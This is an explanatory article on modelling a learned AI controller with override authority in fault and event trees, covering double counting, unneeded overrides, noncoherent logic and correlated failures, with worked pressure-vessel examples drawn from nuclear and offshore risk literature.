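# Representing an AI component as both hazard source and safety barrier in fault and event trees

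## Fault trees, event trees and a component with two roles

Fault trees and event trees are diagrams that engineers use to work out how an accident could happen and estimate how often it will. A fault tree traces one unwanted event back to its causes, while an event tree follows a disturbance forward to its possible outcomes. *PFL* (Nicoletti, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues, 2023), a paper on a formal logic for fault trees, dates fault tree analysis to the early 1960s and lists the US Federal Aviation Administration and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) among the bodies that require it. The NRC published the standard text, *Fault Tree Handbook* (1981), by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues. Two decades later, NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) still called it the leading technical source.

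Analysts usually give each component one role in a fault tree or event tree. For example, a pump fails and starts an accident sequence, or a valve opens and stops one. A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by an engineer. Once it has authority to act on its own judgment, it is harder to assign a single role. It can start an accident sequence, stop one that something else started, or cause harm by intervening when nothing was wrong.

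### Fault trees

The root of a fault tree is the top event, the failure that the analyst wants to explain. Gates connect this event to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one does. The leaves are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further because failure data exist at that level or more detail would serve no purpose.

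Nicoletti and colleagues formalise this by giving each basic event the value 1 if it has happened and 0 if it has not. An OR gate is 1 if any input is 1, and an AND gate is 1 if every input is 1. A cut set is any set of basic events that brings the top event to 1. A minimal cut set is a cut set that contains no smaller cut set, so if any one of its events had not happened, the rest would not be enough to bring the top event to 1.

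Vesely and colleagues teach the method on a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. When the tank reaches its threshold pressure, a pressure switch opens, relay K2 opens in turn, and the pump loses power. If the pressure switch sticks, a timer should break the circuit after 60 seconds of continuous running. The top event is rupture of the tank after pumping starts, and the whole tree reduces to one line, with a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND:

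rupture = T + K2 + (S · S1) + (S · K1) + (S · R)

T stands for a failure of the tank itself, K2 for relay K2 sticking shut, and S for a failure of the pressure switch. S1, K1 and R stand for failures of the start switch, relay K1 and the timer. Each of the five terms is a minimal cut set. Relay K2 has a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and the tank 5 × 10⁻⁶, while none of the pairs exceeds 10⁻⁸. Because these probabilities are so small, an analyst can add them, which gives about 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ (Vesely and colleagues print 3.4). Relay K2 alone accounts for 86% of the total, and the timer does nothing about a stuck K2. Vesely and colleagues advise removing the timer and fitting a pressure relief valve, because the design monitors the controls when it should monitor the pressure.

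They multiply the two failure probabilities to get the probability of a pair, which assumes that the failures are independent. This assumption doesn't hold if one failure changes the conditions under which another can happen. In that case, they say, the analyst has to define the other input to the AND gate as "B given the occurrence of A" and develop its causes afresh. The notation can therefore already represent dependence, the degree to which one failure changes the probability of another, but it is difficult to know what number to assign.

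### Event trees

An event tree begins with an initiating event, which starts an accident sequence. A barrier is anything that can then stop the sequence. The barriers form headings across the page, usually in the order they would act, and the path splits into success and failure at each heading. Each complete path is a sequence and leads to an end state such as "safe" or "release".

The initiating event carries a frequency, so many per year or per well drilled. The branches carry probabilities, which have no unit. Cross and Youngblood (2018), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment Procedures Guide for Offshore Applications*, a draft guide for oil and gas drilling, work through a small case. A disturbance occurs 0.10 times per unit of time. System A fails to deal with it with probability 0.02. Systems B and C together can stand in for A, and each fails with probability 0.03. If B works and C does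 not, the crew can still soften the outcome, and the crew fails with probability 0.05. The sequence in which A and B both fail has a frequency of

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.03 = 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

The sequence in which A fails, B works, C fails and the crew succeeds has a frequency of

0.10 × 0.02 × 0.97 × 0.03 × 0.95 = 5.53 × 10⁻⁵

and leads to a milder end state. Where several sequences share an end state, their frequencies add. If the crew fails as well, the outcome is as bad as when A and B fail, and that path adds about 0.3 × 10⁻⁵ to the 6.0 × 10⁻⁵.

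Every probability in these products is conditional on what came before it. The 0.03 for System C is its chance of failing given the disturbance, the failure of A and the success of B. It can also depend on which disturbance started the sequence. Cross and Youngblood give the example of the shear ram, a set of blades that cuts through whatever is in the well and seals the well. Its chance of success may depend on whether drill pipe or nothing is in its path, and an accurate analysis has to account for that difference throughout the tree.

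To find the probability of a failure branch, the analyst builds a fault tree with the failure at that heading as its top event. One heading in the drilling example is the annular preventer, a ring-shaped seal that closes around the drill pipe. It works only if it gets hydraulic fluid from one of two control pods, it closes, and the well pressure stays within its rating. Its fault tree has eight minimal cut sets, of which five are single events and three are pairs. The single events include a common cause that disables both pods, and one of the pairs combines failure of the working pod with the driller's failure to switch to the spare.

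The same pods also serve the shear ram, which comes later in the event tree. If both pods fail from a common cause, the ram is already disabled, and multiplying by a separate failure probability for it would make the accident look rarer than it is. Cross and Youngblood avoid this by entering the pod failure as the same basic event in both fault trees, so the software treats it as a single event when combining the trees.

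In the NRC glossary entry *Top event*, the phrase can mean either a heading of an event tree or the starting point of a fault tree. It is safer to use "top event" only for the fault tree and to call the event tree's columns headings.

### Four behaviours and their places

A demand is a situation that requires a barrier. An override is an action by an AI component that replaces or blocks what an operator, a controller or the component's own earlier output would have done. The component can override or refrain from overriding whether or not there is a demand.

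| Situation | Behaviour | Place in the trees |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Overrides and stops the sequence | Success branch under the component's heading in the event tree |
| Demand | Does not act: a failure of omission | Failure branch under the same heading, with a fault tree beneath it |
| No demand | Overrides anyway: an unneeded override, which is a failure of commission | An initiating event if it upsets the process; no accident sequence if it is harmless |
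| No demand | Rightly refrains | Neither tree |

When the AI component correctly refrains from overriding, nothing happens, so neither the fault tree nor the event tree shows it. Analysts still need to record this restraint, because the rate of unneeded overrides means little without the number of operating hours in which no override was needed.

The table leaves out some cases, such as a component that responds to a real demand with the wrong action, closing a valve that it should have opened. This is also a failure of commission, but it belongs on the failure branch, or on its own branch if the result is worse than if the component had done nothing. A heading in an event tree can have more than two branches. Cross and Youngblood, for example, use three for what may lie across the blowout preventer: nothing, drill pipe or casing.

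An AI component that also runs the process can push it out of bounds through ordinary control actions, with no override involved. This starts a self-caused sequence, an accident sequence whose initiating event the AI component itself produced. The frequency of the initiating event goes at the left-hand edge of the event tree, and an analyst can build a fault tree beneath that event just as beneath a heading. The same software then appears in the event tree twice, first as the source of the initiating event and further right as a barrier against the sequence.

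Human operators already have both roles. Cross and Youngblood name human error as a source of initiating events, and several of their drilling sequences depend on a driller failing to notice or respond to trouble that has already begun. They add that the two kinds of error need different treatment. For an initiating event, the analyst has to count the opportunities for error, such as the number of storms a year that require the crew to realign the ship. For a response, the analyst needs the probability of error on that one occasion. The same distinction applies to a learned controller, for which human operators are probably a better model than hardware.

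### Why a relief valve is an easier case

A relief valve lets fluid out when pressure passes a set point, but it can also create a hazard by opening when it should not. On 8 February 2016, with the Perry nuclear plant at full power, 13 of its 19 safety relief valves opened for no apparent reason. Eleven closed again almost immediately and two stayed open, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Special Inspections*. Risk models account for both roles. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Performance of Relief Valves at U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power Plants* covers both the probability that a valve fails on demand and the frequency of initiating events.

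The valve is manageable because an engineer can list in advance nearly everything it might do wrong. NRC's *Issue 165*, a safety review of spring-actuated valves, lists failure to open when challenged and failure to close after opening. A third failure is opening unprompted, as happened at Perry. Vesely and colleagues give an equally short list for a doorbell: it stays silent when someone presses the button, rings when nobody has, or keeps ringing after the button is released. A comparable list for a learned controller would have to cover every command it can issue in every state of the plant. Breaking the software into parts would not shorten the list much, because no part simply works or fails the way a spring or a valve seat does.

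When a learned controller creates a hazard, often nothing has broken. Vesely and colleagues distinguish failures, in which a component cannot do its job, from the wider category of faults, which also includes a component working properly at the wrong time. In their example, a drawbridge lifts without warning because its attendant gave an untimely command. The bridge has not failed, since its mechanism obeyed the command, but the event is a fault in the system, which includes the attendant. A learned controller that vents a healthy vessel is like the attendant. Its hardware is sound and its program has run as built, so hardware failure rates are a poor guide to how often this will happen.

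The valve also responds only to pressure, so a single probability of failure per demand describes it tolerably well. A learned component responds to a pattern of readings, so its chance of acting correctly can depend on what started the sequence. If the sequence began because the component misread the plant's state, that error may well persist when recovery is needed. An event tree can hold a different branch probability for each kind of initiating event, but estimating those probabilities is harder than representing them.

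Vesely and colleagues insist that a system whose design has changed needs its own analysis. They had hardware in mind (they treat an aircraft that has lost one of its four engines as a new system), but the point extends easily to retraining, which can alter a component's responses even in situations nobody meant to change. A failure probability estimated from demands before retraining describes the earlier version of the controller. When a plant replaces a worn valve with a new one of the same model, nearly all of the old record still applies. After retraining, how much still applies is a matter of judgment, and it could be very little.

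### A pressure vessel with invented numbers

Suppose a learned controller runs a pressure vessel and has override authority, with a mechanical relief valve as backup. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Overpressure sequences that other causes start | 0.10 a year |
| Overpressure sequences that the controller's own errors start | 0.05 a year |
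| Share of the sequences started by other causes on which the override fails | 0.1 |
| Share of the self-caused sequences on which the override fails | 0.8 |
| Unneeded overrides | 0.5 a year |
| Share of the unneeded overrides that cause overpressure | 0.02 |
| Share of demands on which the relief valve fails | 0.01 |

The relief valve is independent of the controller by assumption, so its failure probability stays at 0.01 whatever the controller has done. The controller's override fails with probability 0.1 on problems that start elsewhere and 0.8 on problems the controller caused. Analysts often treat success as certain when they multiply along a path, because most barriers seldom fail. Cross and Youngblood warn that this gives wrong results when failure probabilities are large, so the shortcut can't be used for an override with a failure probability of 0.8.

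The controller affects this vessel's accident frequency through its control errors, its overrides on demand and its unneeded overrides. Before combining the figures, an analyst needs to establish which events would be counted twice, how much the controller's failure in starting a sequence changes its chance of recovering from it, and how much credit (the reduction in accident frequency claimed for a barrier) is due to the controller's power to override.

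## Where double counting enters and how to remove it

An analyst who treats the vessel's controller as an ordinary barrier will add up the overpressure sequences, 0.10 a year from other causes and 0.05 from the controller's own errors. The analyst then multiplies the total by the failure probabilities of the override and the relief valve:

(0.10 + 0.05) × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year.

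Suppose instead that the controller ran the vessel but could not override. All 0.15 sequences a year would reach the relief valve, and the accident frequency would be 1.5 × 10⁻³. The naive calculation credits the override with reducing this frequency by a factor of 10, but the corrected factor is only 2.5. Part of the gap comes from using 0.1 for sequences that the controller started itself, and part from leaving out the unneeded overrides. An analyst who takes the initiating frequency from the plant's own records can inflate the credit further.

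### One fault under two names

Suppose the controller misreads a rising pressure as steady and keeps feeding the vessel. One analyst enters this as the initiating event "controller overfeeds vessel". Another, working on the fault tree for the override, enters "override does not detect overpressure". The same misreading may cause both events, but the trees give them separate probabilities. Multiplying 0.05 by 0.1 gives 0.005 unstopped sequences a year, which treats the two events as independent. Replacing 0.1 with the vessel's figure of 0.8 for self-caused sequences gives 0.04 a year, eight times as many.

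Within one fault tree, Boolean algebra removes the double counting. If M is the misreading and both inputs of an AND gate contain it, M · M reduces to M. A misreading with probability 0.05 then contributes 0.05, not 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. *Cut Set Analysis*, a chapter on the FaultTree software, warns that calculating gate by gate from the bottom can give a wrong result when an event recurs under AND gates, and gives reduction to minimal cut sets as the usual remedy. The reduction works only if both analysts have used the same name for the misreading, as Cross and Youngblood did for the control pods in their drilling example.

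Accounting for a shared basic event can also lower the calculated probability of a sequence. Knudsen, Smith and Calley (2022), in *Issues and Approaches Regarding Success Terms for Probabilistic Risk Assessment Models*, give an example with three systems, in which one basic event, C, alone disables both the first system and the second. On the sequence where the first system works and the other two fail, C cannot have happened. Their software, SAPHIRE, deletes every combination of failures that would also have disabled the first system, which leaves one of the original four. With every basic event set to a probability of 0.3, the exact probability of the sequence, given the initiating event, is 0.009, whereas multiplying the probabilities of the three headings as if they were independent would give 0.059. Wrongly assuming independence can therefore overstate a sequence's probability, although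 it understates it when one fault both starts the sequence and disables the barrier against it.

A basic event shared by the initiating event and a barrier is awkward to handle in an event tree, because an initiating event has a frequency and a barrier has a probability. The analyst needs to know how often the misreading arises and how likely it is to persist when the override should act. It is usually simpler to give self-caused sequences their own path, with their own branch probability under the override heading. For the vessel, that probability is 0.8, which might reflect a misreading that persists after the sequence starts.

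Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, propose a more general method. For each group of dependent events, the analyst records the joint probability of every combination of occurring and not occurring, and uses these instead of multiplying separate probabilities. In a century of the vessel's operation, for example, other causes start 10 sequences and the override misses 1 of them, while the controller starts 5 and the override misses 4. The controller therefore starts a third of the 15 sequences, and the override misses a third. If the two were independent, as multiplying assumes, a ninth of the sequences, or fewer than 2, would be both started by the controller and missed by the override, but 4 are.

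Real risk studies contain errors of this kind. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, fuel storage companies sent Britain's Health and Safety Executive studies of how they prevented tanks from overfilling. These studies used layers of protection analysis (LOPA), a simplified method that multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the failure probability of each barrier. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined seven of them in detail. Some handled dependence between initiating events and barriers inconsistently. Some also divided an initiating event into several smaller errors and multiplied their probabilities, which could have made the initiating frequency unrealistically low. If three slips each have a probability of 0.1, the probability that all three occur is 0.001 if they are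 independent, but close to 0.1 if the first makes the others almost certain.

Human error dominated many of the figures in those studies, so the parallel with a learned controller is fairly close. In one case, site operators watched the tank gauges and stopped the transfer by hand if the level rose too far. The high-level alarm was independent equipment, but the response to it was also a manual shutdown, so both defences relied on people acting in time. Chambers and colleagues accepted the companies' information without checking it and looked at a small sample, so their review can't show how common the error is.

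### Saves counted twice

Plant records are an obvious source for the initiating frequency. *Specific Is Better Than General*, a paper for an American Institute of Chemical Engineers conference, cites industry guidance that failure rates from actual data are more accurate than generic values. This is good advice, but overpressure records are collected with the override already working, so they omit any sequence it stops before the pressure passes the limit.

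Other causes start 0.10 sequences a year. The override stops nine in ten of them, so the record contains only 0.01 a year. An analyst who takes 0.01 as the initiating frequency and then credits the override will calculate that 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year reach the relief valve. The correct figure is 0.01, because the recorded frequency already excludes the sequences that the override stopped.

The error grows as the override becomes more reliable. If sequences begin at a rate f and the override fails on a share p of them, the recorded rate is f × p, and crediting the override again gives f × p². The result is too low by a factor of 1/p, which is 10 here and would be 100 for an override that failed once in a hundred demands.

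The simplest way to remove the double counting is to use the recorded frequency as the demand rate on the relief valve and take no further credit for the override. This gives the right accident frequency, provided the controller and the plant stay as they were when the data were recorded. It doesn't show how much the override contributes. To find that, the analyst has to add the events the override stopped back into the recorded frequency.

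The analyst can recover the original demand rate by dividing the recorded frequency by the override's failure probability from tests (0.01 / 0.1 = 0.10). If the test figure is wrong, the recovered demand rate and the claimed benefit of the override will be wrong too. The accident frequency is unaffected, because the analyst divides by the figure and then multiplies by it again.

The other way is to count the overrides themselves, but harmless unneeded overrides can be mistaken for saves. In the vessel, the override stops 0.09 sequences a year that other causes started and 0.01 that the controller started. It also acts 0.5 times a year when there is no demand, and 0.49 of those actions do no harm. The log therefore records 0.59 overrides a year followed by normal pressure, and 0.06 overpressures. An analyst who counts every override followed by normal pressure as a save would conclude that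 the override fails about 9% of the time, when it fails on a third of genuine demands. To separate saves from unneeded overrides, someone has to judge what would have happened without each one, and a successful override removes much of the evidence.

Records from before the plant installed the controller avoid the problem of hidden saves, but they include only the 0.10 sequences a year from other causes, not the 0.05 a year that the controller would later start.

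### Accidents that unneeded overrides cause

In the vessel, 2% of the 0.5 unneeded overrides a year cause overpressure, which adds 0.01 overpressures a year. This equals the number from all outside causes that the override fails to prevent. The naive model cannot represent the added overpressures because its initiating events cover only process upsets and control errors, and its override heading applies only after a sequence has begun.

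Specialists in human reliability, who estimate how often operators make mistakes, found the same gap in nuclear risk studies. *Human-centered modeling in human reliability analysis* (Mosneron-Dupin, Reer and colleagues, 1997) collected nine cases in which plant staff took an action the situation did not require. At Three Mile Island in 1979, coolant was escaping through an open relief valve and automatic injection would have controlled the loss. Operators disconnected the injection pumps, and the loss continued until the core was damaged. At Davis-Besse in 1985, operators started auxiliary feedwater by hand before the automatic equipment would have. The start failed and the plant lost both auxiliary pumps.

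Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues found that risk studies of the time hardly dealt with such actions. They give an example from the handbook of THERP, an established method for estimating human error. The analysis covers operators who fail to switch emergency cooling to recirculation within two minutes of a low-water alarm, but not operators who switch too early or in an accident that does not call for it.

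They propose a set of branches that fits an event tree better:

| Does the situation require action? | Possible branches | Equivalent for the vessel's controller |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct action | The override stops the sequence |
| Yes | No action, or action too late | Failure of omission |
| Yes | Unrequired action | The controller takes some other, wrong action |
| No | No action | The controller rightly refrains; the analyst does not model this |
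| No | Unrequired action | Unneeded override |

Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues avoid the phrase "error of commission" because one such error can occupy two branches. An operator who starts pump A instead of pump B has both failed to act on B and taken an unrequired action on A. A controller that opens the wrong valve during an overpressure also fails in both ways, so that case may need its own branch.

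The cases focus on actions that the operator intended, because these are harder to recover from. In most of them, someone else had to correct the mistaken intention. A learned controller that overrides because of a misreading is in a similar position, since its own readings don't reveal the mistake.

An unneeded action isn't always harmful. At Obrigheim in 1972, staff bypassed a switch on an open drain valve so they could close it. Closing the valve stopped the loss of coolant, which automatic injection would have controlled anyway. The vessel calculation therefore multiplies the rate of unneeded overrides by the chance that one does harm.

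The nine cases show that such actions happen and can matter a great deal, but they don't give a rate because there is no count of the occasions when operators rightly didn't intervene. Simulators can supply some of the missing data. Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues report that the French utility EDF found two unwarranted actions in simulator runs, one of them shutting down safety injection after a loss of coolant, and included both in a plant risk study.

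### Splitting the initiating events by cause

The correct calculation keeps the different causes apart until each has met the override, and only then adds them:

accident frequency = [(others' rate × share the override fails to stop) + (self-caused rate × share the override fails to stop) + (unneeded overrides × chance of harm)] × failure probability of later barriers.

For the vessel:

| How the sequence starts | Rate a year | Share that reaches the relief valve | Frequency at the relief valve |
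|---|---|---|---|
| Other causes | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Controller's ordinary control errors | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Unneeded overrides | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Total | | | 0.06 |

The relief valve fails on one demand in a hundred, so the accident frequency is 0.06 × 0.01 = 6 × 10⁻⁴ a year, four times the naive figure of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. Without the power to override, the frequency would be 1.5 × 10⁻³ a year, so the override reduces it by a factor of 2.5.

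Most of the lost credit comes from the self-caused sequences. In the naive model, 0.015 overpressures a year reach the relief valve. Using an override failure probability of 0.8 for the controller's own errors raises this to 0.05, and adding the unneeded overrides brings it to 0.06. An analyst who needs a single failure probability for the override on genuine demands should use 0.05 / 0.15, or one third. That average holds only for this mix of causes. If the controller's own errors doubled to 0.10 a year, the average would rise to 0.45 even though the override had not changed.

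The split also changes which improvement looks most useful. In the naive model, halving the override's failure probability from 0.1 to 0.05 halves the accident frequency. In the correct model, the same improvement on externally caused sequences reduces the frequency only from 6 × 10⁻⁴ to 5.5 × 10⁻⁴. Halving the number of control errors would reduce it to 4 × 10⁻⁴.

LOPA can already handle the split, because its worksheets can list each initiating cause in a separate row, and a barrier credited in one row may get no credit in another. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) recommends assessing all the credible initiating events of a scenario together, because assessing them one at a time is likely to underestimate the risk reduction the plant needs. Process Improvement Institute (2026) defines an independent protection layer as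 one that can stop a scenario independently of the initiating event and of every other layer. The vessel's override might meet that definition in a scenario that starts with a failed pump, but not in one that starts with the controller's own misreading.

The split can introduce a new double count. An unneeded override that upsets the process also starts a self-caused sequence, so an incident log might include it among the controller's errors. The analyst would then count it twice, in the self-caused row and in the row for unneeded overrides. The vessel's 0.05 covers only ordinary control actions, and any sequence that begins with an override belongs in the last row. That row is calculated as if the controller never reverses a harmful override. If it reversed one in five, the total would fall only from 0.06 to 0.058.

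A similar overlap arises when an analyst asks how much of the risk is due to the controller. Beeson and Andrews (2003), in *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis*, distinguish an initiator, whose failure sets off the accident, from an enabler, whose earlier failure allows something else to set it off. They note that parts of a safety system can usually only be enablers, because the system is inactive until something goes wrong. The vessel's controller is both. Of the 0.06 overpressures a year that reach the relief valve, it starts 0.05: 0.04 through control errors and 0.01 through unneeded overrides. It also fails to stop 0.05 on genuine demands: 0.01 from other causes and the same 0.04 from its own control errors. If the analyst also counts an unreversed override as a failure to stop, the second figure becomes 0.06. Either way, the figures for the two roles add up to more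 than the total because both include the 0.04 from control errors.

The formula also assumes that the same later barriers apply to every route. That assumption failed at Three Mile Island, where operators disconnected the equipment that was controlling the accident. Suppose one in ten of the vessel's harmful unneeded overrides also disabled the relief valve. That route alone would then cause about 1.1 × 10⁻³ accidents a year, and the total would be 1.6 × 10⁻³, slightly worse than having no override. An analyst should therefore check what each override can disable before multiplying by 0.01.

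### The same event with and without a NOT

The difficulty of a component with two roles also appears in the logic. For a single occasion, let D mean that the situation calls for action, A that the component acts, and V that an unneeded act does harm. With ¬ for "not",

harm = (D · ¬A) + (¬D · A · V).

The first bracket represents a failure to act, and the second a harmful, unneeded override. A is negated in one but not the other, so neither acting nor refraining is always safe.

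Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, call a system coherent if every component matters and a further failure can never improve the system's state. A fault tree made only of AND gates, OR gates and failures is coherent. The formula above is noncoherent, so ordinary minimal cut sets, which list only events that have happened, can't represent it. The analyst instead needs its prime implicants, which are minimal combinations of events that have happened and events that have not. These are the two brackets in the formula.

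Much of the standard software works with minimal cut sets all the same. If an analyst drops the negated events, the formula becomes

harm = D + (A · V).

Of the eight possible combinations of D, A and V, three are harmful under the original formula and five under the shortened one. In the two extra combinations, the situation called for action and the component acted, so the shortened formula counts every successful intervention as an accident. *A Modern Fairy Tale* works through a similar formula and gives the general rule that dropping negations can add harmful combinations but never remove any.

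Suppose 20 of 1,000 occasions require action, the component acts on 90% of those 20 and on 5% of the other 980, and an unneeded act does harm 2% of the time. The original formula gives 20 × 0.1 = 2 harmful outcomes from omission and 980 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.98 from unneeded acts, for a total of about 3. The shortened formula gives about 21. Without the component there would be 20 harmful outcomes, so the shortened formula makes a useful barrier appear slightly worse than no barrier.

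Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Prime Implicants for Modularised Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Binary Decision Diagrams*, explain that analysts remove success states because their probability is usually close to 1. Dropping ¬D changes the result very little because it holds on 98% of occasions, but ¬A has a probability of only 0.1 on an occasion that calls for action. Knudsen and colleagues found a smaller distortion in their example, where leaving out the success terms gave a total of 0.944 against an exact 0.710. They suggest multiplying each sequence by a separately calculated probability of success, which reduced the total to 0.723.

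These errors overstate the risk, but other shortcuts in the same software understate it. Epstein and Rauzy (2010), in *Can We Trust PSA?*, compared the usual method with exact results on a nuclear event tree with 181 sequences. They found wrong answers in a significant proportion of cases, but caution against drawing firm conclusions from one model. One shortcut they describe is truncation, which discards cut sets below a chosen probability. If the software keeps a thousand cut sets at 10⁻⁹ and discards a million at 10⁻¹¹, it underestimates the risk about tenfold. Truncation could also understate the risk from unneeded overrides, because a learned component may make them in thousands of different plant states, each too rare to meet the cutoff.

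For the two-role formula there is a simple way out. The analyst replaces A with two events: N, the component fails to act when the situation calls for action, and U, the component acts when it does not. The formula becomes

harm = (D · N) + (U · V),

with no negations. On the 1,000 occasions it again gives 2 + 0.98. This is the same division that Mosneron-Dupin and colleagues make when they ask first whether the situation requires action, and it is why the vessel calculation needs no special software.

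The division needs more care if acting can also do harm on a genuine demand. If V now means that acting would do harm whether or not there is a genuine demand, the formula is (D · ¬A) + (A · V), and it has a third prime implicant, D · V. When D and V are both true, harm follows whether or not the component acts. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews show the same effect with a car approaching a red light. If the car behind fails to stop and a car crossing the junction keeps going, the first car is hit from behind if it stops and hits the crossing car if it doesn't.

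Having A in both brackets also upsets the usual way of ranking components. PTC's *Birnbaum Importance*, a page from a software manual, defines the importance of an event as the probability of the top event if it happens minus the probability if it does not. Let d be the share of occasions that call for action and v the chance that an unneeded act does harm. If the component always acts, the probability of harm is (1 − d) × v, and if it never acts, the probability is d. The importance of A is therefore

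(1 − d) × v − d.

With v at 0.02, the sign depends on how often D occurs:

| Share of occasions that call for action | Importance of A | Effect of acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | +0.019 | Raises the risk |
| 0.01 | +0.010 | Raises the risk |
| 0.02 | −0.0004 | Almost none |
| 0.10 | −0.082 | Lowers the risk |

The measure compares always acting with never acting, so it ignores how well the component tells the two situations apart. The importance can also be close to zero even when the component affects whether harm follows. This happens at a share of 0.02, as in the 1,000 occasions above, although on about 40 of those occasions harm depends on whether the component acts. It needs to act on 20 of them, and acting would do harm on about 20 others.

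Andrews and Beeson avoid this cancellation by calculating the two effects separately and adding them. Their example is a gas detection system in which the alarm sounds but both the process shutdown and the power isolation fail. The working alarm is part of that failure, but they advise against making it less reliable. It is better to reduce how often conditions arise in which a working part contributes to harm. For a learned controller, this means reducing misreadings in normal operation, because a general reluctance to override would also make it miss some chances to prevent accidents.

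## How far causing a sequence and failing to stop it go together

Suppose the vessel's override fails on 10% of the overpressure sequences that start elsewhere and on 80% of those the controller starts. These figures are invented, but there are good reasons to expect the second to be higher.

If the pressure gauge drifts low, the reading looks safe, so the controller keeps feeding the vessel and doesn't override its own command. A second gauge would help only if its signal avoids the processing that corrupted the first. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, mention the 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia. Airbus uses differently designed software channels in its flight controls, which have a very good record. However, the software that filtered spikes out of the angle-of-attack readings had no differently designed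 backup, and its poor algorithm led to the accident.

A learned controller can both cause a sequence and fail to stop it even when its readings are accurate. It converts the readings into a representation, an internal description of the plant's state that it learned to form in training. If the training data contained few blocked outlets, the representation may not distinguish a blocked outlet from an ordinary slow fill. The controller will then feed the vessel when it shouldn't and fail to vent it.

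The training objective can also link the two decisions. If training penalised lost production more heavily than brief overpressure, the controller may feed too much and vent too late even when its estimate of the plant's state is correct, so extra sensors would not fix the problem.

### Easy and hard situations

Software engineers met the same problem when they tried to improve reliability by having separate teams write two versions of a program. Littlewood and Rushby cite a series of experiments showing that separately written versions tend to fail on the same demands. So if each version fails on one demand in a thousand, engineers can't assume that both will fail on only one in a million.

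Eckhardt and Lee proposed in 1985 that some situations are harder than others to write a program for, whoever writes it. If version A fails, the situation was probably a hard one, so version B is more likely to fail too. Littlewood and Miller extended this explanation in 1989.

Let θA(x) be the probability that A fails in situation x, and θB(x) the same for B. These are the difficulty functions. Within a single situation, the theory treats the two failures as independent, so both fail with probability θA(x) × θB(x). Averaging over all the situations that occur gives

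P(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(θA, θB),

where pA and pB are the average failure probabilities. The covariance is positive when A and B find the same situations hard, zero when their difficulties are unrelated, and negative when each tends to do well where the other does badly. Dividing by pA gives the figure that an event tree needs:

P(B fails, given that A failed) = pB + Cov(θA, θB) / pA.

Suppose nine situations in ten are easy, and A and B find the same ones hard.

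| Situation | Share | A fails | B fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |
| Hard | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.6724 |
| Average | | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.0676 |

If the failures were independent, both would occur in 1% of situations. They occur together in 6.8%, and the difference of 0.0576 is the covariance. Once A has failed, B fails with probability 0.68, compared with 0.10 on average.

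Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions share one difficulty function, so the covariance could not be negative. Littlewood and Miller allowed the functions to differ, as they might if the teams used different methods. Suppose a different tenth of situations is hard for B, and B handles A's hard situations as well as its own easy ones. Both then fail in only 0.36% of situations, which is less often than if their failures were independent. This is a reason to build a backup on different principles, as nuclear plants do when one protection channel responds to temperature and another to pressure or flow.

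### One controller at two moments

The same formula applies if A is the controller's ordinary control decision and B is its later decision whether to override. The same software makes both decisions, so situations that are hard for one are likely to be hard for the other. In the example, the controller makes 100 wrong control decisions in 1,000 situations, 18 in easy situations and 82 in hard ones. The override then fails in fewer than 1 of the 18 and about 67 of the 82.

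Testing the override on sequences that the controller did not start would not reveal this. If pumps and valves fail as often in easy situations as in hard ones, those tests would give a failure rate of about 0.10, but the controller's own errors tend to occur in the hard situations.

Making control errors rare helps because it leaves far fewer self-caused sequences, but the controller is no better at stopping those that remain. Suppose the controller makes a wrong control decision in 1 in 100 hard situations and 1 in 10,000 easy ones. A million situations then produce 1,000 errors in hard situations and 90 in easy ones, and the override fails on about 822 of these 1,090 errors, or 75%.

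Each time the override tries again, it is less likely to succeed. In the original example, it fails on 68% of the controller's errors at its first attempt. If it fails, the situation is even more likely to be a hard one, and a second attempt fails 82% of the time. This holds only if something random, such as sensor noise, changes between attempts. A trained network that uses no random sampling gives the same output for the same input, so if nothing changes, every further attempt fails.

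Recovery becomes more likely if the situation changes before the second decision. Suppose that half the time the controller then faces a new situation, drawn from the same mix of easy and hard ones. The override's failure probability on sequences the controller caused falls from 0.68 to 0.39, which is still nearly four times the average.

An analyst can represent this in an event tree by splitting the path by difficulty before the override heading. Tolo and Andrews give the general principle that two events linked only through a third become independent once the state of the third is known. The analyst could then use a failure probability of 0.02 on the easy path and 0.82 on the hard one. The split is difficult to make in practice because people often learn which situations were hard only after the controller has failed in them.

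### Operators who make an accident worse and then have to recover

Nuclear analysts have dealt with a similar problem in people. The operators who cut back the injection at Three Mile Island wrongly believed that the system held too much water, because the water level was high in the pressurizer, the tank that controls reactor pressure. A light on the control panel also wrongly suggested that the leaking relief valve had closed. As long as these two indications stayed the same, checking them again only supported the operators' earlier decision. The leak continued for more than two hours, until a supervisor arriving for the next shift had someone close a backup valve in the same line.

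Cutting back the injection took away equipment needed to control the accident. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Errors of Commission in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2000), errors of commission with this effect are among the most significant.

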